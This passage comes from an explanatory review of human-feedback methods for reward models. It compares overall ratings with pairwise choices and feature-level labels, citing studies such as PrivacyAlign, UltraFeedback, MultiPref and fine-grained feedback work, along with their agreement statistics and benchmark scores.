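The researchers attribute the full ratings model's lead largely to the amount of data it was trained on. With similar amounts of data, the model trained on choices did better on average and on four of the six scores. The ratings model scored slightly higher on a test of factual, mathematical and coding correctness (63.2 against 62.5) and on RM-Bench (68.6 against 68.1). The full model's lead is also uncertain, because the averages were 65.9 for ratings and 65.8 for choices when the researchers repeated the scoring with ten random seeds.

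The datasets are only roughly matched in size, because a rated example contains one answer and a comparison contains two. The prompts also came from different collections. Each model learned from one kind of label, so the experiment doesn't test whether combining the two kinds helps.

In a second experiment, the model with 19 features scored 63.9 on RewardBench v2, while one trained on 240,000 *UltraFeedback* examples with five features scored 54.6. Having more features seems to have helped, but the data for the 19 features came from several sources, which may have helped just as much.

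*UltraFeedback* recommends rating separate qualities over giving overall ratings, but its comparison of the two has a similar problem. GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when rating separate qualities, but only one at a time when giving overall ratings. Seeing the other answers could have made its standards more consistent, whatever it was rating.

### An overall choice, two labels and a reason

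Yes-or-no labels are a simpler kind of feature rating. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected them for AI agents that send messages or take other actions on a user's behalf. An agent that has read someone's email and calendar may reveal a private detail or leave out something the recipient needs to know.

The dataset contains 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. For each pair, annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted relevant information. They also chose the better response and explained their judgements. After submitting, they saw an AI-written list of the information in each response and could revise their answers.

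| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Leak | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Omission | 75.8% | 0.12 |

The feature labels were no more consistent than the overall choices. Agreement on omissions was barely better than chance. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

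The omission labels also show how a rating can turn into a comparison. Annotators didn't see the emails and other records the agent had used, so they largely judged whether a response omitted something by comparing it with the other response. The same response might therefore get a different label if it appeared next to a shorter one.

Tamber and colleagues turned the annotations into a reward in two ways. In the first, they trained a reward model on the annotated responses and then used it without the annotations. In the second, they gave a language-model judge the choices, labels and reasons that people had provided for the same prompt, and asked it to compare new responses. The judge scored each pair from −2 to +2 in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. A response's reward was its average margin over the others.

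The researchers found that the judge with access to the annotations can outperform the trained reward model. This suggests that reasons may be more useful as guidance on a specific case than as text for a reward model to imitate, which is how Wang and colleagues used them in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The approach has narrower use, however, because it needs human annotations for every training prompt, while a trained reward model can score prompts without them.

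### The missing test with equal labelling time

The most direct way to test whether feature questions about text are worth annotators' time would be to give two groups the same number of hours. One group would make only overall choices, and the other would also compare the answers feature by feature. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest experiment is in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Workers did one of two tasks, each taking about six minutes per question. In one, they compared four answers in pairs. In the other, they marked irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information in a single answer. The researchers trained one reward model on the comparisons and three on the marked errors, one for each kind. A language model trained with the three error models did better on every kind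 of error than one trained with the comparison model, in both human and automatic evaluations.

The workers who marked errors never compared answers on individual features, though, and none of the reward models combined the workers' labels with overall choices. The workers also marked where each error was, so the researchers could reward a language model sentence by sentence. This can help even with a single feature. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used the same automatic toxicity detector to score either whole texts or each new sentence. The toxicity of the language model's worst outputs was 0.130 with whole-text scoring and 0.081 with sentence-by-sentence scoring.

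CH-Wang and colleagues also collected choices and marked passages, but they trained the language model directly, without a reward model. Their annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark or how to label them. The researchers attribute this low agreement partly to annotators leaving out points they would have accepted if asked.

Some existing text datasets include the feature-level comparisons needed for this training. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote their own dimensions and stated which of two responses was better on each. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only MultiPref's overall judgements.

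MultiPref also gives some idea of which questions would be worth annotators' time. In the analysis in *Diffusion Reward Models*, annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness in 43% of pairs, almost as often as on overall preference (46%). They agreed completely on harmlessness in 87% of pairs.
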